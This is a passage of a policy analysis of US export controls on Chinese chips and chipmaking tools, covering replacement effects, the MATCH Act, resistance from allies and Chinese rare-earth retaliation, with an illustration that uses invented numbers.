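Ansgar Baums, in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), argues that using leverage destroys it. His evidence is the Chinese chip industry's poor record before the controls. Chinese planners were writing strategy papers about their dependence on foreign chips by 2009. In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund, which raised about $20 billion and received another $32 billion in 2019. Baums calls the early results unimpressive. Some of the money was lost to corruption, but the bigger problem was that Chinese technology companies could buy better and cheaper products abroad. A phone maker competing with Apple had no reason to use a worse chip to support a domestic supplier.

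Export controls took that choice away. Boss Dai, a Chinese technology blogger whom Baums quotes, wrote that SMIC, the chip-packaging company JCET and even Huawei had paid little attention to small Chinese suppliers until the American restrictions. A supplier with a captive customer earns revenue and sees its machines run in a working factory, where engineers find faults that a laboratory test would miss. Huawei has also sent its own engineers to help suppliers improve.

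Baums also thinks the controls made the Chinese state more serious about chips, and cites the investigation of half a dozen industry managers for corruption. Those investigations began in the summer of 2022, so the rule issued that October cannot have caused them, although the earlier restrictions on Huawei and SMIC may have contributed. The argument about customers is more convincing than this one, because the industry already had political attention.

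A ban can speed up replacement and still cost the target country money, at least until its new domestic industry starts to pay for itself. During the Cold War, the National Academies noted that denying an adversary technology makes it spend its own money on research, including the dead ends that a buyer of finished technology avoids.

### Would China have done it anyway?

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the October 2022 rule, told The Wire China in 2026 that China would have pursued self-sufficiency in chips whatever Washington did. China's official targets support this. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, notes that China's 2014 guidelines already called for domestic production to meet 70 per cent of the country's chip demand by 2025.

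Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council and later led national security policy at the AI company Anthropic, describes China's approach as "buy it until you can make it". In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 interview, he says that once Chinese companies can make a product, Beijing pushes out the American supplier and then goes after that supplier's customers elsewhere. He could think of no sector in which continuing to sell had kept China dependent.

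All three worked on the controls, so they have a reason to believe the controls did not backfire. Their evidence is also stronger on what Beijing wanted than on what it could do. Domestic suppliers met about 30 per cent of demand at the end of 2025, not 70. Baums says Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency for a decade before the bans and made little progress.

Chhabra also concedes part of Baums's case, saying that after the first Trump administration acted against ZTE and Huawei, relying on the United States for advanced technology was a bad bet for Beijing. If so, the early bans changed Chinese behaviour, and the later ones probably changed it less because Beijing had already learned not to rely on the United States.

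*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (June 2026) gives some support to the view that the trend toward self-reliance extends beyond the restricted technologies. The study links Chinese patent applications from 2000 to 2025 to the scientific papers they build on. By 2025, the patents were more likely to connect to Chinese science than to any other country's, and the study describes the increase in self-reliance as broad. Bans on chips and chipmaking tools can hardly explain a broad change. But a factory may still need a Dutch machine to make a product whose patent rests entirely on Chinese research, so the study is better evidence about restrictions on scientific knowledge than about restrictions on equipment.

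### Huawei after 2019

Huawei's revenue peaked at 891 billion yuan in 2020, the year after BIS put it on the Entity List, and fell by 29 per cent in 2021. Its phone business collapsed after it lost access to advanced chips and Google's version of Android. Revenue then recovered to 860 billion yuan in 2024 (Fortune, 2025) and 880.9 billion in 2025, slightly below the 2020 record (Deccan Herald).

Supporters and critics of the controls can both use these figures. Huawei survived, though many people in 2020 thought it would not. But if its revenue had grown by a modest 5 per cent a year after 2020, it would have reached about 1,140 billion yuan in 2025. Its actual revenue that year was more than a fifth lower. Estevez says the Entity List is meant to deny a company American technology, not to put it out of business. By that standard, the important question is how far Huawei has replaced that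 technology.

Huawei has replaced a good deal of what was restricted. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that it switched its 5G base stations to older 28-nanometre chips that it could still get. In 2023, four years after the listing, it launched the Mate 60 phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Baums expected the American chip company Qualcomm to lose sales of 60 million chipsets in 2024 as a result. Huawei (2026) reports spending 192.3 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 21.8 per cent of its revenue. The Standard's *Huawei posts 22 percent growth in annual revenue* reports that the company has spent heavily on chips, software and manufacturing tools to reduce its reliance on restricted American technology.

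Some of what looked like replacement was evasion of the controls. The Cipher Brief cites congressional testimony that Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC in Taiwan to make about two million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that go into its Ascend AI processors. Huawei designed these processors, but they are not evidence that China could manufacture them.

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that this might be achievable for older chips and packaging but was not credible for the most advanced chips. Even if Ren misses the target, the network is good evidence for Baums's argument, because the restrictions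 led China's most capable technology company to organise the domestic suppliers it used to ignore.

### YMTC after 2022

The memory maker YMTC lost access to American equipment in 2022 and turned to Naura and AMEC. It is a more direct test of the argument than Huawei because the replacement products are easy to identify.

Nationally, Chinese toolmakers' share of the equipment that Chinese factories bought also rose, from about 10 per cent to 35 per cent in the three years to 2025. Eight years of state funding before the October 2022 rule had raised it to only about 10 per cent. This acceleration is probably the best evidence that restrictions speed up replacement.

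This evidence doesn't show how much of the increase the restrictions caused. Chinese toolmakers had been improving for years and might have started to win orders around then anyway. Beijing can also press new factories to buy domestic equipment, as it now does, without any foreign ban. But forcing a chipmaker to buy a worse machine puts it at a disadvantage if its competitors can buy a better one. After an American ban, Beijing sacrifices much less by imposing this policy, because the chipmaker couldn't buy the better machine anyway.

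### Catching up without a ban

China can take over an industry without export controls prompting it to, as it did with solar power and lithium-ion batteries. In solar, the Chinese government subsidised demand at home, and companies drew on Australian academic expertise and Californian venture capital. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that China accounts for 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and 80 per cent of lithium-ion battery supply.

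Both industries were growing fast, and neither had an incumbent that was decades ahead. By contrast, foreign manufacturers have sold airliner engines to China for decades with only brief interruptions, and the Chinese alternative is still in trials. But this is a case of selling a product while withholding the knowledge needed to make it.

Restricted items vary just as much in how quickly China replaces them. Chinese companies have made rapid progress in etching machines since 2022, but after seven years without access to Dutch extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, China still has only a prototype. AMEC benefited from a protected market because it had an etching machine to sell. No Chinese company had an EUV machine to sell, so the ban could only encourage the state to pay for research, which takes longer and may fail.

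Banning an item just as Chinese companies start to make passable versions of it delays them little and may remove the last obstacle to replacement, because that is when those companies would benefit most from captive customers. Officials may be tempted to act at that stage because the American lead looks most threatened then.

### What the Cold War estimates can show

Few people have tried to put a number on delay. In 1978, Maurice Mountain estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) estimates that the Western lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985, largely because the Soviet Union had acquired Western manufacturing equipment.

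Over roughly a decade, the Soviet Union obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics. In one year in the early 1970s, it illegally acquired 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon for chips, and 99 diffusion furnaces, which alter the silicon's electrical properties. A CIA paper from the 1980s reported that Soviet officials had equipped Zelenograd, their counterpart to Silicon Valley, from scratch with Western technology. The CIA put the remaining gap with the West at about five years.

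Taken at face value, these figures imply that leaks took about six years off the Western lead, and that a watertight embargo might have preserved those years. There are several reasons not to take them at face value:

- The Pentagon was campaigning for tighter controls when it published its estimate.
- Much of the information came from Soviet intelligence documents that a KGB officer had passed to France. A panel of American experts warned in 1987 that their authors may have exaggerated their successes to impress superiors.
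- Other estimates disagreed. A 1983 intelligence assessment, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind in general but as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* gives the 1987 panel's own judgement that the Soviet Union was about five to ten years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and was not closing the gap. The panel was unconvinced by both the method and the conclusions of a Pentagon study of how much money Western technology had saved the Soviets and what this had cost the West.

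Even a reliable estimate of the gap wouldn't show what caused it. Gustafson (1981) concluded in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND Corporation study, that obstacles inside the Soviet economy held back technology far more than the strictest Western embargo could. Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas, and trying a new process put the quota at risk. In one case recounted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the managers of a chemical plant made its British supplier rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified "using both hands, three times counterclockwise". But Gustafson thought the case for controls was clear for the armed forces' priority projects, where Soviet engineers were skilled enough to learn from foreign technology.

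The 1987 panel even suspected that copying the West had kept the Soviet Union behind by tying it to outdated equipment. But the Soviet experience is a poor guide to whether bans speed up replacement in China, or whether selling China technology would keep it dependent. Soviet planners assigned suppliers to factories, so Soviet toolmakers did not compete for customers as Naura and AMEC do, and an embargo could not give Soviet toolmakers a protected market in the same way.

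Gustafson found that a country learns more from imported technology when its own engineers are already good. Chinese engineers are good, so China probably learns more from each machine or chip it buys than the Soviet Union would have. Their skill also helps them replace a restricted item sooner. A control on China may therefore prevent more learning each year than one on the Soviet Union did, but stay effective for fewer years.

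### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose China needs a certain machine. If American and allied companies keep selling it, Chinese companies will take 15 years to make a good replacement. If Washington and its allies ban sales today, Chinese companies will take seven years, because they will gain customers and subsidies. With the ban, China goes without the machine for seven years, but it stops depending on foreign sellers eight years earlier than it otherwise would have.

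Washington could also wait and impose the ban later. If progress is steady, Chinese companies complete a fifteenth of the work each year without a ban and a seventh with one. After ten years of normal sales, they would have done two-thirds of the work. The remaining third would take about 2.3 years (7 ÷ 3) under a ban.

| When the ban starts | Years of denial | When China can replace the machine |
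|---|---|---|
| Now | 7 | Year 7 |
| Year 3 | 5.6 | Year 8.6 |
| Year 10 | 2.3 | Year 12.3 |
| Never | 0 | Year 15 |

If the next three years matter most, Washington should impose the ban now. The ban will deny China the machine for the whole period, and Washington will lose leverage only later, when less is at stake. If the main danger is a crisis in year ten, an immediate ban is a mistake, because China will have had its own machine for three years by then. If Washington waits, it can still threaten a ban when the crisis comes, and a ban imposed then would be effective for about 2.3 years.

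Officials have to weigh both possibilities. Suppose denial is worth 10 points a year for the next three years and 1 point a year afterwards. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance of a crisis in year ten, when denial would be worth 30 points. A ban now is worth 34 points over seven years (three years at 10 and four at 1), while saving it for the crisis is worth 6 points on average. But if denial is worth only 1 point a year from the start and the chance of a crisis is 50 per cent, a ban now is worth 7 points and saving it is worth 15 on average.

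The result depends heavily on the 15-year figure, which nobody can observe once a ban is in place. If Chinese companies would have replaced the machine in nine years anyway, an immediate ban gives up only two years of dependence, and waiting until year ten would leave no leverage to use. The case for waiting weakens as the replacement times with and without a ban get closer, so it matters a great deal whether Estevez and Chhabra are right about Beijing's intentions.

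The illustration also assumes that a cut-off takes effect at once, but China could keep using machines and chips it has already bought. It could also stockpile more of them if it saw the crisis coming, so leverage over durable goods is harder to save than the table implies.

### Use the leverage now or keep it?

Chhabra's case for acting now rests on how quickly AI will advance. In September 2025 Chhabra expected "transformative capabilities" within three years and argued that even a 60 or 70 per cent chance of this would justify taking more risks to slow China down. In Chhabra's view, China had the engineers, electricity and money, and lacked only the hardware. If Chinese companies will eventually make that hardware whatever happens, the case for restrictions depends on who has it during the decisive years.

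This is the first version of the illustration, with nearly all the value in the next three years. The argument is strong if the forecast is right. Chhabra's employer competes with Chinese AI developers and had an interest in the conclusion, though that doesn't make the forecast wrong. A bigger problem is that the forecast covers only September 2025 to September 2028, so a new control that takes a year to negotiate and another year to take effect would come too late. If the decisive years turn out to be the 2030s, today's bans will have encouraged China to prepare for those years.

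Those who would rather keep some leverage in reserve worry that restricting an item speeds up its replacement. *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, January 2023) described the October 2022 rule as a bet that weakening China immediately was worth more than keeping leverage for later. The bet depended on the assumption that China could not recover by developing its own equivalents. The article accepted this assumption for the short term but described it as much more doubtful in the long term.

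Pottinger has proposed a "jet-engine strategy" that would do some of both. The United States and its allies would keep selling China most chips but restrict the tools and parts needed to make them. China would depend on imported chips for longer, and its leaders would have to consider that they could lose those imports if they attacked Taiwan. Pottinger compares chips to oil, saying the aim would be to stop China from becoming OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, rather than to cut off its supply.

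An advantage of the strategy is that it leaves Chinese chipmakers without captive customers, since a Chinese company that can buy foreign chips has less reason to put up with domestic ones. But it gives Chinese toolmakers captive customers, and their sales since 2022 suggest that they would benefit from this. The strategy also conflicts with Chhabra's aim if the chips on sale include the best AI chips, because China could train powerful models on them for as long as peace lasted. Pottinger would withhold chips for supercomputers and advanced weapons, but a military laboratory and an online shop can use the same AI chip.

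Supporters of selling AI chips to China argue that developers who build on American hardware and software will find it hard to switch away. Chhabra and Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him, both doubted this. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Anthropic trains on Amazon's, so companies with purely commercial motives have already managed without Nvidia. A Chinese company with government backing could probably do the same.

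Estevez says export controls are still working, because China can't yet make comparable chips or equipment, and he would not have let Nvidia sell the H200. But he also says controls lose force with time and are worth keeping only until China can produce something as good. On this view, their declining force is a reason to use the time well, above all to keep American technology moving ahead. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) goes further and argues from economic history that investment in innovation is more likely to preserve a lead than export controls, which have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run.

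Estevez's parity test doesn't account for quantity, which a control can still limit after Chinese companies match the restricted item's quality. But the test gives officials a reason to set an end date for each control and to check, as that date approaches, whether the item still qualifies.

Restricting less now may not restore the leverage that earlier bans used up. Baums opposes the controls but thinks that even if Washington lifted them, China would keep removing Western technology from its supply chains. Beijing also influences how dependent its companies remain. When the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged state-linked companies from buying it.

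## How do allies and Chinese retaliation limit the choice?

The United States cannot restrict most of the remaining leverage points alone, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea make the products or their key parts. China also has leverage, mainly through rare earths, and has used it to get American controls suspended. A control that looks strong on technical grounds can therefore fail because an ally won't join it, or do the United States too much harm because China retaliates.

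### Who holds the leverage

Washington can act more or less alone on only a few things, such as KLA's inspection machines and most chip-design software. ASML's lithography machines are Dutch, and two German companies supply parts for them: Zeiss makes the optics, and Trumpf makes the lasers for the EUV models. Tokyo Electron of Japan sells around 90% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals and develop the printed pattern. Japanese companies also make most of those chemicals. South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's AI chips.

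The United States has some leverage over foreign chipmaking machines because they contain American parts. ASML builds light sources in San Diego at Cymer, which it bought in 2013. An order to stop supplying those light sources would hurt ASML badly, but it would also hurt Intel, Micron and every other American chipmaker that needs ASML's machines, so a narrower order covering only machines bound for China is a more believable threat.

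### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

No ally had agreed to match the October 2022 rule when BIS issued it. Officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but published nothing about it. In March the Dutch trade minister told parliament that controls were coming, and Japan announced its own. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July and the Dutch controls on 1 September.

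Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export control list, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The Netherlands controlled exports of ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, starting with the NXT:2000i, and some deposition tools. Neither government named China as the target.

Dutch and Japanese controls cover listed machines and little else, whereas the American rules also restrict particular buyers, uses and servicing. Companies in those two countries could still sell SMIC an unlisted machine and send engineers to service it.

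BIS narrowed one of these gaps on its own. In October 2023 it claimed authority over shipments of two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese plants because the machines contained American parts. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing, so ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington. The MATCH Act would apply this method more generally. Washington would claim jurisdiction over an ally's machines, and the ally could end the claim by adopting the same control.

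### The MATCH Act, step by step

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill that lawmakers from both parties introduced in April 2026. It would have banned sales of DUV machines to the whole of China, restricted five named Chinese companies by law, and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. Later that month a House committee took up a revised version, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gives allies 240 days and works as follows:

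1. Within 90 days, officials list the "key chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese plants that matter most.
2. Meanwhile, diplomats ask the allies to control that equipment countrywide, to refuse nearly all sales to the listed plants, and to require licences for servicing machines there.
3. By day 240, officials tell Congress which allies have done so. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is visibly on its way.
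4. The Commerce Department must apply American controls to the machines of any ally that has not complied.
5. Officials may lift those controls if the ally complies later, and must restore them if they find that it has weakened its own.

The Act would lapse after five years.

Under the bill, equipment counts as a key chokepoint if American law can reach it and no "country of concern", such as China, makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. This test is closer to the definition of a leverage point than most earlier American tests, and officials would apply it again every year. But the bill also sets a minimum list, based on the controls in force in January 2026, which would stay the same even if Chinese companies caught up. The test also doesn't account for how long catching up would take.

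The bill would extend American controls to any foreign machine that contains any controlled American content, or even one chip that American technology presumably helped to make. BIS could also bar American companies from supplying parts for machines going to China, or cancel the exemptions that Dutch and Japanese toolmakers now have.

The committee's version exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix. But it treats every Chinese toolmaker as a restricted plant, so it would also control the Japanese components in China's new lithography machines.

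The bill would require ASML to get a licence to service machines already in China at listed plants. It defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote advice. Officials would apparently start from a presumption of denial. SMIC would keep its machines but would have to maintain them without ASML.

A longer deadline gives allies a better chance to comply but China more time to buy. If ASML kept shipping immersion machines to China at the 2024 rate of 90 a year, Chinese factories would receive about 37 more in 150 days, 59 in 240 days and 74 in 300. Even 300 days may be too short for a willing ally. Japan's controls came into force 289 days after the October 2022 rule, and the Dutch controls came into force 329 days after it.

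### Agreed or imposed?

The Dutch government told Politico in November that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then decided to appeal directly to Congress (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma was reportedly cutting short an official visit abroad to spend two days lobbying in Washington (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

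Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch government also argues that deciding what Dutch companies may export is a matter of national sovereignty, and it would presumably say so even if ASML could sell every machine elsewhere.

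Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He added that Europe's own controls work and that "there is no leakage".

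Šefčovič may be right that few machines leave Europe illegally, but supporters of the bill are complaining about legal sales. Their evidence includes sales that ASML and Tokyo Electron made to Chinese customers American companies had lost. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) argues that American companies can't sell certain tools to China while allies still can. It describes this as allies buying and reselling American technology, which misses the main problem, since ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly sell their own machines.

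Representative Michael Baumgartner, who sponsored the MATCH Act in the House, says it would stop sales of the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Brian Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the bill. He argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China probably couldn't make its own chips for years without these tools. That is an overstatement, because Chinese factories already own hundreds of the machines. The bill would more plausibly limit how quickly those factories could expand.

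The Europeans have not explained how dialogue would close the servicing gap, which has been open since 2022, but the sponsors have not said how they would keep European cooperation after forcing it. The US needs that cooperation because Dutch customs officers oversee the machines that leave Dutch airports for China, and BIS has few staff abroad. Coercion would also give European and Japanese toolmakers a stronger reason to replace American parts. For some parts a replacement already exists, such as the DUV light sources from Japan's Gigaphoton, which compete with Cymer's.

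The allies would probably comply in part. In 2023 and 2024 the Dutch accepted controls on particular models of new machines. A ban on selling or servicing immersion machines anywhere in China would require them to give up much more, including business with Chinese factories that make chips for cars.

The MATCH Act has moved quickly since the European meeting. On 8 December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, still suggested that it was too broad and might slip to 2027. Later that day a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). McGuire told the reporters that this version of the MATCH Act was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that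 companies can currently sell to China. The House could vote within days.

### From gallium to rare earths

China produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in radar and power chips, and most of the world's germanium, which is used in infrared lenses and fibre optics. It is also a leading producer of antimony, used in ammunition and night-vision equipment. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and makes about nine-tenths of the strong magnets that contain them. Missiles and fighter aircraft need these magnets, as do the dozens of small motors in a modern car.

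According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China*, most of China's mineral controls since 2023 have been responses to U.S. actions. The timing supports this account, although Chinese officials describe the controls as ordinary national security measures.

| Date | What China did | What it followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Required licences for gallium and germanium | The October 2022 chip rule |
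| October 2023 | Required licences for graphite | The October 2023 chip rule |
| August 2024 | Required licences for antimony | Probably US talks with allies on chipmaking tools |
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | The December 2024 chip rule |
| February 2025 | Required licences for tungsten and four other metals | US tariffs |
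| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths and magnets | US tariffs |
| October 2025 | Added five rare earths and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods | The Affiliates Rule |

The first reply took nine months. The reply to the December 2024 rule took one day, so officials must have prepared it in advance.

The early controls did limited damage. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) found that prices rose, but buyers had stockpiled and some metal probably still reached the United States through third countries. Officials in Beijing used the licence applications to learn who was buying what. The Commission similarly says that China's licensing system lets officials demand the names of foreign customers and map the supply chains behind them.

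The April 2025 licences were much more damaging. China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell from several thousand tonnes in a normal month to about 1,200 tonnes in May. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that month because it lacked magnets, and Suzuki stopped making the Swift in Japan on 26 May, 52 days after the announcement. Manufacturers keep few magnets in stock, and they order them in particular shapes and grades, so they couldn't simply buy similar ones from another supplier.

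### What Washington traded for magnets

In April 2025 BIS restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, fearing that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly on stock it could no longer sell. In May American and Chinese negotiators agreed in Geneva to lower tariffs, and the Americans expected China to resume magnet exports. When China granted few export licences, Washington restricted exports of chip-design software, ethane and some aircraft engine parts to China.

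Design software was well suited to bargaining because its suppliers could stop and resume service at once. Negotiators settled on terms in London in June. In early July the software companies learned they could sell to China again, and later that month Nvidia said the government would license its H20 chip. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the chip was part of the agreement on magnets. Chinese magnet exports had recovered to about 3,200 tonnes in June.

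Washington had imposed the software ban to trade it away, so lifting it did little harm except to the suppliers' reputation for reliability. But it had restricted the H20 for security reasons, and the chip was no less useful for running AI models when Washington gave way in July. After that, Beijing had reason to treat any American control as negotiable. The Chinese government also turned out not to want the H20 very much. Within weeks its officials were questioning Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it.

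### The October rules and the truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, and ten days later Beijing announced controls modelled on America's own. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value; the usual American threshold is 25 per cent. Beijing also copied the direct product rule, claiming authority over some materials made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. It said it would examine applications connected with advanced chips case by case.

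President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. In November China also suspended its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year, but the April 2025 licence requirement stayed in place.

Five days after the American rule on remote computing took effect in November 2026, China extended the suspension of its 2024 export ban on strategic metals to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users remains in force. The extension doesn't cover the October 2025 rules, which Beijing had suspended under separate notices.

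The short extension is useful to Beijing because, if Congress passes the MATCH Act in December, China can respond by letting the ban return at the end of January. The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule runs out on 10 January, so each government would have to decide within weeks of the vote whether to renew its part of the truce. China's embassy had already attacked the three bills in July. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes its spokesperson on "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains but reports no specific threat.

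Officials withdrew the software ban by letter, but they couldn't do the same with a control that Congress required by law. Such a control would be more credible and would reassure those who feared that the administration would trade it away. But negotiators would have less to offer the next time China cuts off magnet exports.

### Retaliation against allies

China can punish the governments whose cooperation Washington needs. In February 2026 it banned exports of goods with military uses to 20 Japanese firms and barred foreign companies from passing such goods on to them, according to Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining*. One target was TDK, a large magnet maker, which suggests Beijing may use its controls to hold back companies that could replace Chinese suppliers. The dispute was over the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, but Beijing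 could use the same method against a country that joined a ban on chipmaking tools.

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which is on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule applied to Nexperia too. The day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared that the company's technology would leave Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70 per cent of its chips. Honda was cutting production in North America before the end of October, and the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control in November.

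The Dutch government will remember this when deciding whether to match an American control. Washington can promise to share the burden, for example by lending magnets from a common stockpile or finding a buyer in Arizona for ASML's surplus machines. The committee's version of the MATCH Act calls for officials to report on what incentives allies might need but provides no money for those incentives.

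### Whose leverage lasts longer?

In *The Burn and the Choke*, a War on the Rocks essay, Camba (2026) asks whether American or Chinese leverage would last longer if both countries used theirs fully. Camba compares the two on five measures and finds the United States ahead on all of them.

| Measure | Chinese rare earths | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Durability: how long does it hurt? | Mostly at the start, until high prices attract new suppliers | For years, because China cannot learn from technology it doesn't have |
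| Replaceability: how hard is it to find a substitute? | Ores and refining methods exist elsewhere, though heavy rare earths will take longer | The United States and its allies control about 90 per cent of chipmaking equipment |
| Precision: does it hit only the target? | No, because it also raises prices for Chinese magnet makers | Yes, through technical thresholds |
| Feedback: does use strengthen or weaken it? | Weakens it by encouraging investment in other countries | Strengthens it, because Chinese purchases of permitted chips pay for American research |
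| Sustainability: can the user keep it up? | Pollution and rising costs make this harder | Yes, thanks to deep capital markets and large technology companies |

Camba concludes that rare-earth coercion "burns out" while chip leverage grows. Camba's point about new suppliers is sound, as several mines and refineries are under construction in allied countries. But even if they open on time, they would not weaken China's position until the early 2030s. The Chinese Academy of Engineering panel's estimate implied that China would replace its own dependencies between 2031 and 2036. If both forecasts are right, American leverage would outlast China's by a few years at most.

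Japan's experience also suggests that China's rare-earth leverage fades slowly. China cut off Japan's supplies in 2010, when Japan bought more than 90 per cent of its rare earths from China. The Japanese government responded with a package of about $1.2 billion for foreign mines, stockpiles and recycling. Fifteen years later, according to the Commission, Japan still depended on China for 60 per cent. Rhodium adds that Japan's effort to avoid Chinese metals seems to have pushed some magnet makers to move to countries where they could keep using them.

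Camba applies the feedback measure unevenly. New mines in Australia count against China's leverage, but the customers that Naura and AMEC gained from American bans don't count against America's. The argument that Chinese purchases pay for American research applies to chips still on sale, so it supports selling more chips rather than restricting them. The comparison of precision is also doubtful, because China can target its controls. Carnegie thinks China chose niche metals to hurt strategic industries without disturbing whole commodity markets, and a licensing system lets officials supply one buyer and refuse another.

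The larger problem is that the five measures leave out speed. Car plants stopped within eight weeks of China's April 2025 licence requirements. SMIC was still expanding four years after the October 2022 rule, and Chinese AI models remained months behind American ones. The United States might well win a ten-year contest, but in 2025 it had to decide within weeks whether to accept closed factories, and it chose to negotiate. Camba acknowledges that Beijing's threats won the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which is a considerable success for leverage that is supposed to weaken over time.

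Stockpiles could make Chinese retaliation less effective. Camba reports that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets, while the American defence stockpile would keep selected military production going for several months. A year's stock wouldn't end the dependence, but it would delay the harm from retaliation, which is so effective now because it acts quickly. Building a stockpile would also be much quicker than building a refinery.

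### Choosing with allies and retaliation in mind

An official comparing possible controls should estimate how much of China's supply each would stop. Suppose American companies make 40 per cent of a certain machine and Japanese companies make the rest, with capacity to spare. If Japan doesn't join, an American ban may barely reduce what China can buy, and American companies will still lose their sales. The Dutch are the only suppliers of EUV machines and already refuse to sell them to China, so enforcing that control needs no new agreement. A Dutch refusal to sell immersion machines would cut off nearly all of China's supply of them, but the Dutch are now resisting that step.

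How well allies are likely to comply also affects how to design a control. A ban on new sales to advanced plants, which the Dutch government has partly accepted before, may achieve more than a countrywide ban that it resists and enforces reluctantly. But the narrower control is worth offering only if it also covers servicing, where the Dutch and Japanese rules leave the largest gap.

The damage from China's retaliation is harder to estimate, because it doesn't depend only on how much the control hurts China. The Affiliates Rule restricted no new kinds of items, yet China responded with its widest controls so far. The rule on remote computing restricted something Chinese AI companies badly wanted, but an extension of the truce followed within a week. Beijing may have been saving its retaliation for the MATCH Act, or it may have thought the rule easy to tolerate.

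If a minor control can provoke as much retaliation as a major one, officials have a reason to avoid minor controls. They should also consider the harm that retaliation could do outside the chip industry. The April 2025 shortage first hit car makers, which had no part in the dispute over chips and which BIS would not normally consult before restricting an etching machine.
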